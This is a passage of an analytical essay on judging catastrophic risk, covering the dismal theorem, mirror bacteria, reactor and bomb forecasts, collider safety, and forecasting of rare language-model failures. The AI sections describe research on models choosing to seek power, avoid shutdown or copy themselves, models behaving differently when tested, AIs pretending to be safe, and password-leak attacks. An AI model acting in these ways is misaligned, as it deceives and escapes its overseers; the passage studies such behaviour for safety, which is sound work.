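The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, defends maximin for cases where a technology has a "nontrivial" chance of causing a catastrophe and nobody can calculate that chance precisely. He was answering the computer scientists behind *AI Snake Oil*, who had argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to justify restrictions. Tokson cites a survey in which, he says, most AI experts put the chance of human extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more. He accepts that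 this figure is a rough guess, but thinks it would be absurd to do nothing while waiting for a better one.

We can reach that conclusion without maximin. Even if the benefits were worth $1 quadrillion, several years of world output, the break-even probability would be only 1.25 percent, and 10 percent is eight times that. The choice between maximin and cost-benefit analysis matters more when the estimates range from one in a thousand to one in a trillion. Cost-benefit analysis still gives an answer then, but it depends on how much weight each estimate gets.

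If a terrible enough possible outcome is reason to block a trial, anyone can block one by describing such an outcome. Posner's example was the particle accelerator, which a few scientists had suggested might create a "strangelet", a clump of matter that could crush the Earth. Phillips-Robins replies that claims of enormous effects are usually wrong, so we should give them less weight if the evidence for them is poor. In some models, the expected value of a project even falls as its claimed benefit rises. He wants agencies to estimate costs and benefits and also explain in words why the danger is plausible. The cosmic-ray record is a good reason to think the danger from accelerators is not plausible.

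### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that cost-benefit analysis can break down even without an assumption that ruin is infinitely bad. His "dismal theorem" shows how an infinite expected loss can follow from ordinary assumptions about money and limited data. In simplified form, it works like this:

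1. An extra dollar is worth more to people who are poorer. In the usual economic formula, each halving of people's consumption multiplies the value of an extra dollar by a fixed number, such as 4.
2. Suppose the number of times that a catastrophe might halve consumption follows a bell curve, and we know how wide the curve is. The probability of many halvings then falls faster than the value of a dollar rises. The average value of an extra dollar after the catastrophe is therefore finite.
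3. In practice, we have to estimate the width from limited data. Averaging over all the widths that might be correct turns the bell curve into a distribution with a power-law tail.
4. A power law doesn't fall fast enough. If its tail index is 10, then 20 halvings are about 1,000 times less likely than ten, but an extra dollar is worth about a million times as much. The gap keeps growing, so the average is infinite.

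Taken literally, Weitzman's result means that society should give up almost everything it has today to secure a little more consumption after a catastrophe. More data makes the tail of the loss distribution lighter, but it remains a power law for any finite amount of data. William Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, quotes Weitzman's summary that this exposure to catastrophe "can never be fully learned away". Weitzman's result holds even if we know that the distribution is a bell curve and are unsure only of its width, whereas the Bahadur–Savage theorem reached a similar result by assuming that we know almost nothing about the distribution.

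Phillips-Robins cites an estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has a 90 percent chance of causing between 2 and 5 degrees of warming, and a 5 percent chance of causing more than 5 degrees. If the distribution is a bell curve, there is little chance of more than about 6 degrees, but if it has a heavy tail, the chance of more than 10 degrees could be above 1 percent. We can't tell from the data which distribution is right.

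Nordhaus agreed that the choice of distribution is important, but his *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) concluded that the theorem needs special conditions that many uncertain situations don't meet. One of them is an extreme aversion to risk. According to Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe*, Nordhaus objected that the societies in Weitzman's model would spend unlimited amounts to avoid a tiny risk. Real people cross roads and take other small risks of death for modest benefits.

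The extreme cases are also physically meaningless, since people would starve long before twenty halvings left them with a millionth of their present consumption. If we set a floor on the worst outcome, the expected loss becomes finite. But as Phillips-Robins notes, it depends heavily on where we set the floor, much as the shadow mean depends on how the tail ends.

Nordhaus also thought that the right amount to spend depends on whether society can use new knowledge to prevent the disaster, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*. If people can measure the damage as it develops and change course, they don't have to pay for complete protection at the start. This approach works well for harm that builds up over decades, as the damage to the ozone layer did, but it is little help against an organism that nobody can recall once it is released.

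Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular mathematics, and that seems the best way to read the theorem. When a catastrophe is possible, our assumptions about the worst outcomes can matter more than all the data we have, even though the expected loss isn't infinite.

### Economic models of learning before deployment

The break-even rule treats a trial as a single decision, but people can also wait and decide after learning more. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose industries can switch to a new technology such as AI. The new technology improves faster than the old one, but it may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, each industry that has switched may be unable to switch back.

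Each industry should wait until the extra output from switching exceeds the expected loss, which is

(chance that the disaster comes now) × (chance of being unable to switch back) × (cost of being stuck)

This is the same break-even rule, except that the probability of a disaster falls with each year that passes without one. In their example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The chance that one is still to come falls to 8.4 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3.3 percent after 40. If a disaster happened, half of the industries that had switched would be unable to switch back, and the damage would be between one and five times their output.

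Suppose the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, no industry should switch for about 18 years, partly because the new technology starts out no better than the old one. The last industry should switch after about 40 years. If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year instead, the first industry should switch after about nine years, but the last only after almost 60. Faster improvement lengthens the wait for the most harmful uses because a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong.

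Without regulation, companies would switch to the new technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. A company worth $1 billion can't lose more than that, so if it expects to earn $10 million from a trial, it breaks even at a 1 percent chance of disaster. If the disaster would kill everyone, the break-even probability for society is 80 million times lower. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the use of the technology according to the harm it could do in each industry. If that is too difficult, regulators could ban the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

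The case for waiting depends on people learning about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which people discover the harm only by deploying the technology. In his two-period model of learning by doing, wider use in the first period raises the chance of discovering any harm before the second.

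Suppose using the technology brings a benefit of 1 but does damage of 10 if it is harmful, and the second period counts 90 percent as much as the first. Without any learning, society should use it only if the chance that it is harmful is below 10 percent. If people learn by doing and can withdraw the technology, they should use it everywhere from the start whenever that chance is below about 17 percent, because a loss now may prevent further losses later. (The formula printed in Gans's draft gives 21 percent, apparently because of a sign error.)

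If people can't withdraw the technology, the first deployment should be smaller. With an 8 percent chance of harm, the best first deployment in Gans's model reaches about 65 percent of possible users. With an 11 percent chance, it reaches about 44 percent, even though society wouldn't use the technology at all if it couldn't learn from the deployment. So even an irreversible partial deployment can be worth the risk for some technologies that look harmful on average.

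In both models, the damage grows with the number of users, so they cover additive harm. With self-propagating harm, a small deployment is about as risky as a large one and people may learn less from it, so Gans's argument for a partial deployment fails. Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for waiting still applies if people can learn about the danger without releasing anything. Gans thinks such learning works best when the laboratory closely resembles the outside world, as it may for drugs and building materials, and less well when the harm depends on how people change their behaviour.

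Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might increase the risk or help people learn. They assume that society cares only about average outcomes. Greater caution about large losses would lengthen the wait.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked everyone not to make mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same form for its proteins and the same form for its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and the scientists thought it would take at least another decade.

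"Confronting risks of mirror life", published in *Science*, concludes that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The article came with a technical report of about 300 pages. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who co-wrote the article, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might respond poorly to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably have trouble attacking it too. Some nutrients are identical to their mirror images, so it might still find enough food to grow. The scientists feared that it could spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They didn't want to rely on built-in safeguards, because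 these could fail and somebody else could leave them out.

Nobody can give a reliable probability for any of this. But even if mirror bacteria were worth $1 trillion, the expected harm would outweigh the benefit if the chance of killing everyone were above one in 80,000. A sceptic would have to be extremely confident to put the risk below that. The real benefit is probably much smaller, because most of the proposed uses, such as drugs that the body breaks down slowly, need only mirror molecules, many of which chemists can already make without a mirror organism. Taleb's criteria lead to the same decision, since the harm could spread, might be irreversible, and is far from ruled out.

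The main objections concern how much other research to stop. Ting Zhu, a biochemist at Westlake University in China who works on mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against halting useful research because of an organism that remains a distant prospect. The researchers who issued the warning also wanted work on mirror-image drugs to continue. The harder cases are research tools that have legitimate uses but would also bring a mirror cell closer. Giving up these tools would mean losing more benefits than giving up the mirror cell, and each tool is less dangerous than the cell.

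Scientists met in Asilomar, Paris and Manchester during 2025 to discuss which research on mirror life should be allowed, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror life. Researchers can check some of the grounds for the warning without making anything that could reproduce, for example by studying how immune cells respond to mirror-image molecules. Such studies are an example of Gans's lab learning, and their results could strengthen or weaken the case for refusing.

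A refusal like this one works only if everyone refuses. Suppose 20 laboratories could each make a dangerous organism, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 64 percent. The 2024 warning is not binding, but it also recommended that funders not support work aimed at creating mirror bacteria, so that the decision wouldn't be left to each laboratory.

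## Can the worst failure be forecast from milder ones?

Engineers use records of a river's height to decide how high to build a flood wall, even in a town that has never flooded. AI researchers have begun to forecast failures in a similar way. They measure how close a system comes to failing in safe tests, then estimate how it will perform in a much larger deployment.

### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a set of data. Its best-known result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, is that under fairly general conditions the rescaled maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution, whatever distribution the values came from. A companion result is that the values above a high threshold tend to follow an exponential tail, a power law, or a tail that stops at some maximum.

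Anyone who knows which of these applies can fit it to the moderately large values and extend it to larger ones. Suppose a river rises above 3 metres on one day in 100 and above 4 metres on one day in 1,000. The forecast for rarer days depends on the type of tail:

| Tail | Height exceeded on one day in 10,000 | On one day in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 5 m | 6 m |
| Power law | 5.3 m | 7.1 m |
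| Stops at 5 m | 4.5 m | 4.75 m |

All three tails fit the two readings exactly. More readings would help us choose among the tails, but the theory doesn't specify how high the threshold must be for a good fit. The lognormal, for example, belongs in theory with the exponential type, but its tail can look heavier over any realistic range of data.

The Bahadur–Savage theorem shows that data alone can't put an upper limit on an average loss. Extreme value theory can make forecasts because it adds an assumption about the tail's shape, so its forecasts are only as accurate as that assumption.

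### Forecasting from the ten highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied this theory to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A developer may test a model on a few thousand queries before users send it billions. An ordinary test records only whether each answer was harmful. If a model answers a dangerous query once in 1,000 attempts, a single attempt will almost certainly produce a refusal, just as it would for a query the model always refuses.

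Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, instead measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The method has five steps:

1. Draw test queries from the same source as the queries expected after release, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Turn each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and has no upper limit. A p of one in a million scores −2.6, 50 percent scores 0.4 and 99 percent scores 4.6.
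3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten points. A straight line here means an exponential tail.
5. Extend the line to a share of one in n, where n is the number of queries expected after release. The score at that point is the forecast for the riskiest of them.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a p of one in 100 million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. The number of zeros halves, from eight to four, when the number of queries grows tenfold. Extending the line repeats this halving with each further tenfold increase, which gives a forecast of one in 100 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and one in ten for the riskiest of 100,000. The developer could make this forecast without having seen a harmful answer.

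To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. They used small samples of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in larger samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Across all the models and sample sizes tested, 72 percent of the forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The other 28 percent must therefore have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of these misses must have involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was under two percentage points.

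Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they give developers false confidence. The line fitted to the top ten queries was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a lognormal distribution to all the queries. Most queries are apparently of little use for forecasting the riskiest ones.

In another experiment, Jones and colleagues tested whether some of the instructions that companies give an AI assistant would make it choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The model answered multiple-choice questions, and the line's forecasts of its highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the lognormal method. But a developer most needs a forecast when the bad choice has not yet been the more likely one in any test. In those cases the line had a smaller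 advantage, with an error of 14 points compared with 18 for the lognormal method.

The method also covers harm from many queries that are each fairly safe. If the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one query causing a failure can be high even when no single query is likely to cause one. A safeguard that blocks only the riskiest queries may therefore not help much.

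The largest deployments in these experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, so the experiments can't show whether the line stays straight beyond that. Jones and colleagues think it could be extended to billions of queries, because that is only slightly further on a logarithmic scale, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. They also assumed that queries after release would resemble the test queries, but people who want to misuse a model will change their queries until something works.

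### How the forecast goes wrong

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) finds that this forecast depends partly on the tail staying straight as far as the deployment's riskiest query. If the highest scores rise faster than the line, the forecast will be too low.

The test also has to include the kinds of query that turn out to be riskiest. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that always works. A test of 900 queries has a 91 percent chance of containing none, while a deployment of 90,000 will contain about nine. If the test contains none, its scores could lie on a straight line and the forecast would still be far too low. A better formula wouldn't help if ordinary queries carry no information about the trick.

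Chance adds a smaller error, usually in the other direction. The method plots the highest of 1,000 scores as if about one query in 1,000 would reach it, but the true rate, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is closer to one in 1,800. This makes high scores look more common than they are, so the line climbs too steeply and the forecast tends to be too high. This may partly explain why only 34 percent of the forecasts in the earlier study were too low, when an unbiased method would be too low half the time. The size of the error depends on the sample and the tail, so nobody can rely on it as a safety margin.

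Schwarzer and Niekum then tried the forecast on real users' prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). In one sample, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

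This result covers one mild failure, an offensive word, on one set of prompts. It is still a reason for caution about the better results on dangerous chemicals, because a single model wrote all of those queries for each topic from the same instructions. Real users' prompts are probably more varied, so a small sample of them is more likely to miss a rare and risky kind.

The error can be even larger if the queries after release come from a different source than the test queries. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even when two sources are very similar by standard measures, their highest scores can differ by any amount in a large enough deployment. Evaluation awareness could cause such a difference, because test queries may score misleadingly low if the model recognises that it is being tested.

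### Training a model to be forecastable

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to change the model instead of the formula. They fine-tune it, which means giving it a little more training, until the line predicts its worst failures well:

1. Split a large set of queries at random into a small test set and a large set that stands in for the deployment.
2. Use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the large set.
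3. Measure the error, and adjust the model's parameters slightly to reduce it.
4. Repeat with new random splits.

A model can become more predictable by failing more often. In one experiment without a safeguard against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the model's highest probability of leaking a secret rose from about 11 percent to more than 50 percent. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore normally block any adjustment that works by raising a query's risk score, and they penalise changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

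The main test was a game in which a small language model had to keep a password secret. About one prompt in 300 was an especially effective kind of attack, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The new training method cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60, and so the error itself by a factor of about eight. Training the model directly not to leak, or correcting the forecast afterwards with a formula, cut the squared error by less than a factor of six. The new method also reduced the risk of a leak about as much as the direct training did.

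In a second test, a program had to find its way across a grid, and a few of the layouts were full of traps. Schwarzer and Niekum's method cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of 14, no better than the factor of 15 from ordinary training to do the task well. When they also corrected both forecasts with a formula, their method cut the error by a factor of 52 and ordinary training cut it by a factor of 26.

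Results on the toxic prompts were more modest. In the first attempts, the training ruined the models' replies. A gentler version left the model able to answer normally and cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of 3.2. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 sets of prompts not used in training.

All the trained language models had at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were artificial. A more basic limit is that the training set has to include the rare kind of query. The method can teach a model to handle a rare attack predictably when a small test misses it, but not an attack that nobody has collected. Training against a score can also make the score less meaningful, for example if the model learns to leak the password later in its reply than the score covers. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original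 version leaked the password in 388 of its replies and the trained version in none.

### Estimating the risk without finding a failure

Importance sampling deliberately makes failures more common, then corrects the estimate for that change. If an altered model gives harmful answers 10 percent of the time, and each is 100,000 times as likely as it would be from the original model, then the original gives such answers about once in a million. This can take far fewer samples than waiting for a failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes an earlier method that needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to measure harmful answers with a probability of around one in 10,000. It also notes that some of these methods need examples of the failure to start from. Schwarzer and Niekum add that causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test, which is a serious objection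 if one of them could be ruinous.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without producing one at all. A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, and Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes following probabilities through the same layers:

1. Describe the possible inputs by a probability distribution instead of a list of examples.
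2. Work out approximately what distribution of numbers those inputs would produce in the first layer, then in the second, and so on.
3. At the end, add a detector that outputs 1 for a catastrophic action and 0 for anything else. The probability of a 1 is the estimate.

Suppose the detector outputs 1 only if 20 features of an action are all extreme at once, and each is extreme one percent of the time. If the features are independent, the probability of outputting 1 is one in 10^40, which is too small to measure by sampling. If they are always extreme together, the probability is one in 100. As with Knight and Leveson's programs, nobody can assume independence, so a good method has to use the network's structure to determine which features go together.

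The center hopes to catch an AI that only pretends to be safe. Such an AI would probably misjudge its situation occasionally and act badly when it should have kept pretending, so its probability of catastrophe would be higher than an honest AI's. Even a rough estimate of that probability could reveal the difference.

The center conceded when it set out this plan that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling. According to *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by the center's Jacob Hilton, the researchers then moved from small language models to theoretical work on simpler networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), they succeeded for networks whose parameters are still random, as they are before training. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the new method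 sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. For rare events, it sometimes came within 30 percent of the true probability, even when that probability was 100 times too low for sampling to measure with the same amount of arithmetic.

A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so its risk of catastrophe has no practical importance. The center says that the method relies on this randomness and would have to change for trained networks. Nobody can predict how often OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 solves simple mathematics problems from an analysis of how the model works, though anyone can measure the rate by running it. Paul Christiano, who has returned to lead the center, uses this example in *Returning to ARC* to show how much work remains. He gives the center about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers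 obsolete, and he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within a year if the approach is going to fail.

### Probability and damage

These methods mostly forecast how likely a behaviour is and leave out how much damage it would do. A 10 percent chance of eliciting an answer that helps someone make a stink bomb is scored the same as a 10 percent chance of eliciting one that helps someone make a nerve agent.

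In principle, the score could be the damage itself. Schwarzer and Niekum come close to this in their grid, where they score the program by how much worse it does than the best possible route. They can calculate this exactly because the grid is a small simulation with a known worst case. For a real artifact, somebody would need a way to calculate the loss from each use without letting the loss happen. Even then, a forecast of heavy-tailed losses would be only as good as the estimate of the tail index.

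The Alignment Research Center says it doesn't yet know how to build a detector that would catch nearly every catastrophe and still allow useful work. For an AI that designs molecules, the detector would have to recognise a lethal molecule from its design, so the original problem of judging an artifact by reading it remains.

### Chicago Pile-1

Physicists in Chicago made a successful forecast of this kind in 1942, when they built the first nuclear reactor. Chicago Pile-1 was a stack of graphite with lumps of uranium inside. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called the reproduction factor, and it corresponds to m in a branching process. The pile becomes critical when this factor reaches 1.

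Uranium always emits a few neutrons by itself. As in any branching process, each leads to a total of about 1/(1 − m) neutrons, or 100 when m is 0.99. The multiplication factor m rises as the pile gets bigger, because a smaller share of neutrons escapes through the surface. A pile that is still safe therefore gives a clear and growing signal as it approaches the critical point.

*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes how the team used this signal. Every night they left indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. They then divided the square of the pile's effective radius by that reading. In theory, this ratio would fall to zero exactly when the pile became critical.

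| Layers built | Foil reading (counts per minute) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 25 | 148 | 270 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

A straight line through the ratios at layers 25 and 36 reaches zero at about layer 50. A line through the ratios at layers 36 and 47 reaches zero at layer 53, and one through those at layers 47 and 54 reaches it at layer 56, where Fermi put the critical point. The forecasts became more accurate as the pile approached that point, and the early ones put it too early, which was the safer error.

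The team also had an earlier forecast from small experiments that could not become critical. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* gives the reproduction factors from these experiments as 1.07 for the uranium metal at the centre and about 1.04 for most of the rest, assuming no neutrons escaped through the pile's surface. Fermi later concluded that these factors were too low by 0.003 or 0.004. This error was in the dangerous direction, and the pile became critical before the builders had finished the planned sphere. The error did no harm because they were taking measurements as they built.

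The builders had also put in strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, well before the critical layer. Any one strip was enough to prevent a chain reaction. Once a day they removed the strips, with precautions, to measure how close the pile was to one. After the last layer was laid, the physicists Walter Zinn and Herbert Anderson were convinced by the measurements that the pile would run once the strips were out. According to Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success*, they locked the control rods and waited until the next day, when Fermi and the others could be there.

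On 2 December the pile ran as expected. Because a small share of the neutrons emerges late, the reaction took about a minute to double even with all the cadmium out, which left plenty of time to stop it.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb with a new solid fuel at Bikini Atoll, in a test named Castle Bravo. Nuclear Weapon Archive gives the forecast yield as 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Warrior Maven's *Those Who Witnessed Castle Bravo Looked Into Armageddon* states that planners positioned ships and observation posts and drew the exclusion zone for a yield of about 5 megatons.

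Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call false the usual explanation for the underestimated yield, which is that the designers counted on the lithium-6 in the fuel and overlooked what the lithium-7 would add. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives a similar explanation, that the designers didn't realise how much the fuel would contribute. Physicists did know little about lithium-7 before the test, and the calculations treated it crudely. But when Los Alamos ran the problem on modern codes, lithium-7 added little to the yield, and a separate calculation at Livermore gave similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other flaw in the original calculations, perhaps in how they described materials under extreme pressure, and think the real reason may never be fully understood.

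This makes Bravo more worrying. If one missing reaction had been the cause, a more careful list of reactions would have prevented the surprise. But seventy years later, experts with far better computers still cannot explain why the forecast was wrong.

The forecast at Bikini was too low by a factor of about 2.5, and as a result the fallout reached people who were supposed to be outside it. The same error would have been a good result among the language-model forecasts, where anything within a factor of ten counts as close.

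The designers couldn't approach the answer through a series of measurements, as Fermi's team had done, because a bomb can't be exploded one layer at a time. The same is true of any artifact that is complete when first used and can cause its greatest harm then. But some dangers do build up in steps. For example, a company could let its AI agents communicate in gradually larger groups, plant a harmless message in one agent, and count how many others it reaches. If the average chain grows from 2 agents to 10, then m has risen from about 0.5 to 0.9, and the company can stop adding connections before m reaches 1. The count would be a useful warning only if a real fault spread in the same way as the harmless message.

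## What can bound the worst case without a trial?

No small test can show that a particle collider won't destroy the Earth, because a single collision might be enough to do it. Physicists have instead based their safety arguments on collisions that had already happened in space. For artifacts without such a record, people can calculate the worst outcome from theory or design the artifact to cap the damage it can do.

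### Collisions in space

Hut and Rees (1983), in *How stable is our vacuum?*, asked whether a collider could smash particles together violently enough to make empty space collapse into a more stable state. The collapse would spread as a bubble at close to the speed of light.

Cosmic rays are particles that travel through space. Hut and Rees estimated that about 100,000 collisions between them had reached energies of at least 10^11 GeV, all close enough that a bubble would have reached us by now. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva reaches at most about 14,000 GeV, about one seven-millionth of that.

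The rule of three turns this into a bound. If N natural collisions, each at least as dangerous as the collider's, have caused no disaster, the chance of disaster per collision is below about 3/N. A collider that makes n collisions therefore has a total risk below about 3n/N. If N were only 100,000, this bound would be useless, because the LHC makes that many collisions in less than a thousandth of a second. But weaker cosmic rays are much more common, so nature has made vastly more collisions at the energies colliders can reach.

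This argument needs very little theory. People have to know that the natural collisions resemble the artificial ones in every way that matters, but not what the more stable state is like or how a bubble would start. Hut explains in *Vacuum Stability* that the 1983 argument did not directly cover colliders that use heavy ions, which are much more complex than single particles, but a separate analysis gave Hut no reason to worry about those either. Strumia (2023) later reached a similar conclusion from theory in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculating that even the most energetic collisions are about as unlikely to start a bubble as empty space is by itself.

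The argument took much more work for black holes. Some theories suggest that the LHC could make microscopic ones. Physicists expect these to evaporate in about 10^−27 seconds, but *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) examines whether one could swallow the Earth if it didn't evaporate.

A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so any black hole it makes would travel at nearly the speed of light. Particles in a collider meet head-on, so a few of any black holes they make might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to capture. The Earth's survival is therefore evidence only about black holes that would stop inside it. Giddings and Mangano calculated that electrically charged black holes would stop in the Earth or the Sun, but neutral ones could pass through both.

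Giddings and Mangano then looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop neutral black holes too. In these theories, gravity is much stronger than normal at short distances, and how fast a black hole grows depends on the distance at which normal gravity takes over. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun dies. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes from cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars known to be at least a billion years old. These ranges overlap and together cover every possible distance, even though Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

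A more powerful machine needs a new comparison. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated the analysis for a proposed collider about seven times as powerful as the LHC.

### The survivorship correction

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, tried to remove survivorship bias from the cosmic-ray argument by using evidence that doesn't depend on our own survival. For example, none of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole in 4.6 billion years, and we might well have survived if one had. This doesn't work for a vacuum bubble, which would reach us at the same moment we saw it, so they also used planets' formation dates. If bubbles were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier than ours. If Thomas is right about the anthropic shadow, however,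 the cosmic-ray argument had no survivorship bias to remove.

They concluded with 99.9 percent confidence that natural catastrophes of these kinds happen to a planet less than once in a billion years. A safety report for a collider at Brookhaven, in New York, had suggested that nature would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as the collider would. Dividing by 1,000 puts the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year.

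Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, replied that we can learn nothing about most of these catastrophes from the Earth's late formation. For example, a black hole that passed through before the Earth existed would not have stopped it from forming. That seems right, but a vacuum bubble would have, so the date may still limit how large that risk could be, and it is the one risk for which Tegmark and Bostrom needed the date.

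Kent also pointed out that, on the most cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven report supports dividing by only 10, which gives a limit of one in 10 billion per year. With 8 billion people alive, that is an average of 0.8 deaths a year, compared with 0.008 at one in a trillion. Kent did not consider even the lower risk reassuringly small, because the end of the Earth would also prevent all future generations from existing.

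### Which artifacts nature has already tried

Tegmark and Bostrom warn that their limit does not cover disasters that only new technology makes possible, such as extinction through engineered microorganisms. Some things an AI makes do have a track record in nature. If an AI proposes a molecule that is already common in food, people have in effect tested it for centuries by eating it at similar doses. An accounting program has no such record, because no natural process has ever run one.

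Organisms are somewhere in between. A bacterium with 5 million letters of DNA has 15 million possible single-letter changes. Perhaps 10^40 bacteria of all kinds have lived on Earth, so every one of these changes has probably occurred in any common species. But there are about 10^65 ways to change ten letters, and no more than a tiny fraction of them can have occurred.

Mirror bacteria have no natural record, as far as anyone knows. Their absence doesn't show that they couldn't survive, because evolution works in small steps and would have to reverse nearly every molecule at once to produce them. People also tend to use AI to find things that don't exist yet, so many of the most valuable artifacts will have no natural record either.

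### Igniting the atmosphere

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the fear that an atomic bomb might start a fusion reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project Astrophysics*. Nature offered no obvious record of atomic bombs in air, so the physicists had to rely on theory. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a 1946 Los Alamos report, LA-602:

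1. Work out how fast the hot air would gain energy if its nitrogen nuclei fused. Where a quantity is unknown, choose the most dangerous plausible value.
2. Work out how fast the hot electrons in the air would lose energy as radiation.
3. Compare the two at every temperature. If the losses are always larger, the air cools and the reaction dies out.

For the first step, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would react. Energy losses still exceeded the energy released at every temperature, but the margin shrank as the air got hotter, to a factor of about 1.6 just above 100 billion degrees. According to the report's summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, only bombs far larger than those under consideration could reach such temperatures. They nevertheless asked for more work because their argument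 was complicated and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at Livermore, calculated that igniting the oceans would require 20 times as much deuterium as they contain and a bomb of 20 million megatons, more than a million times the yield of Castle Bravo.

LA-602 came a year after the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945. Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity, because the physicists' conclusions were then based on longer extrapolations from known facts.

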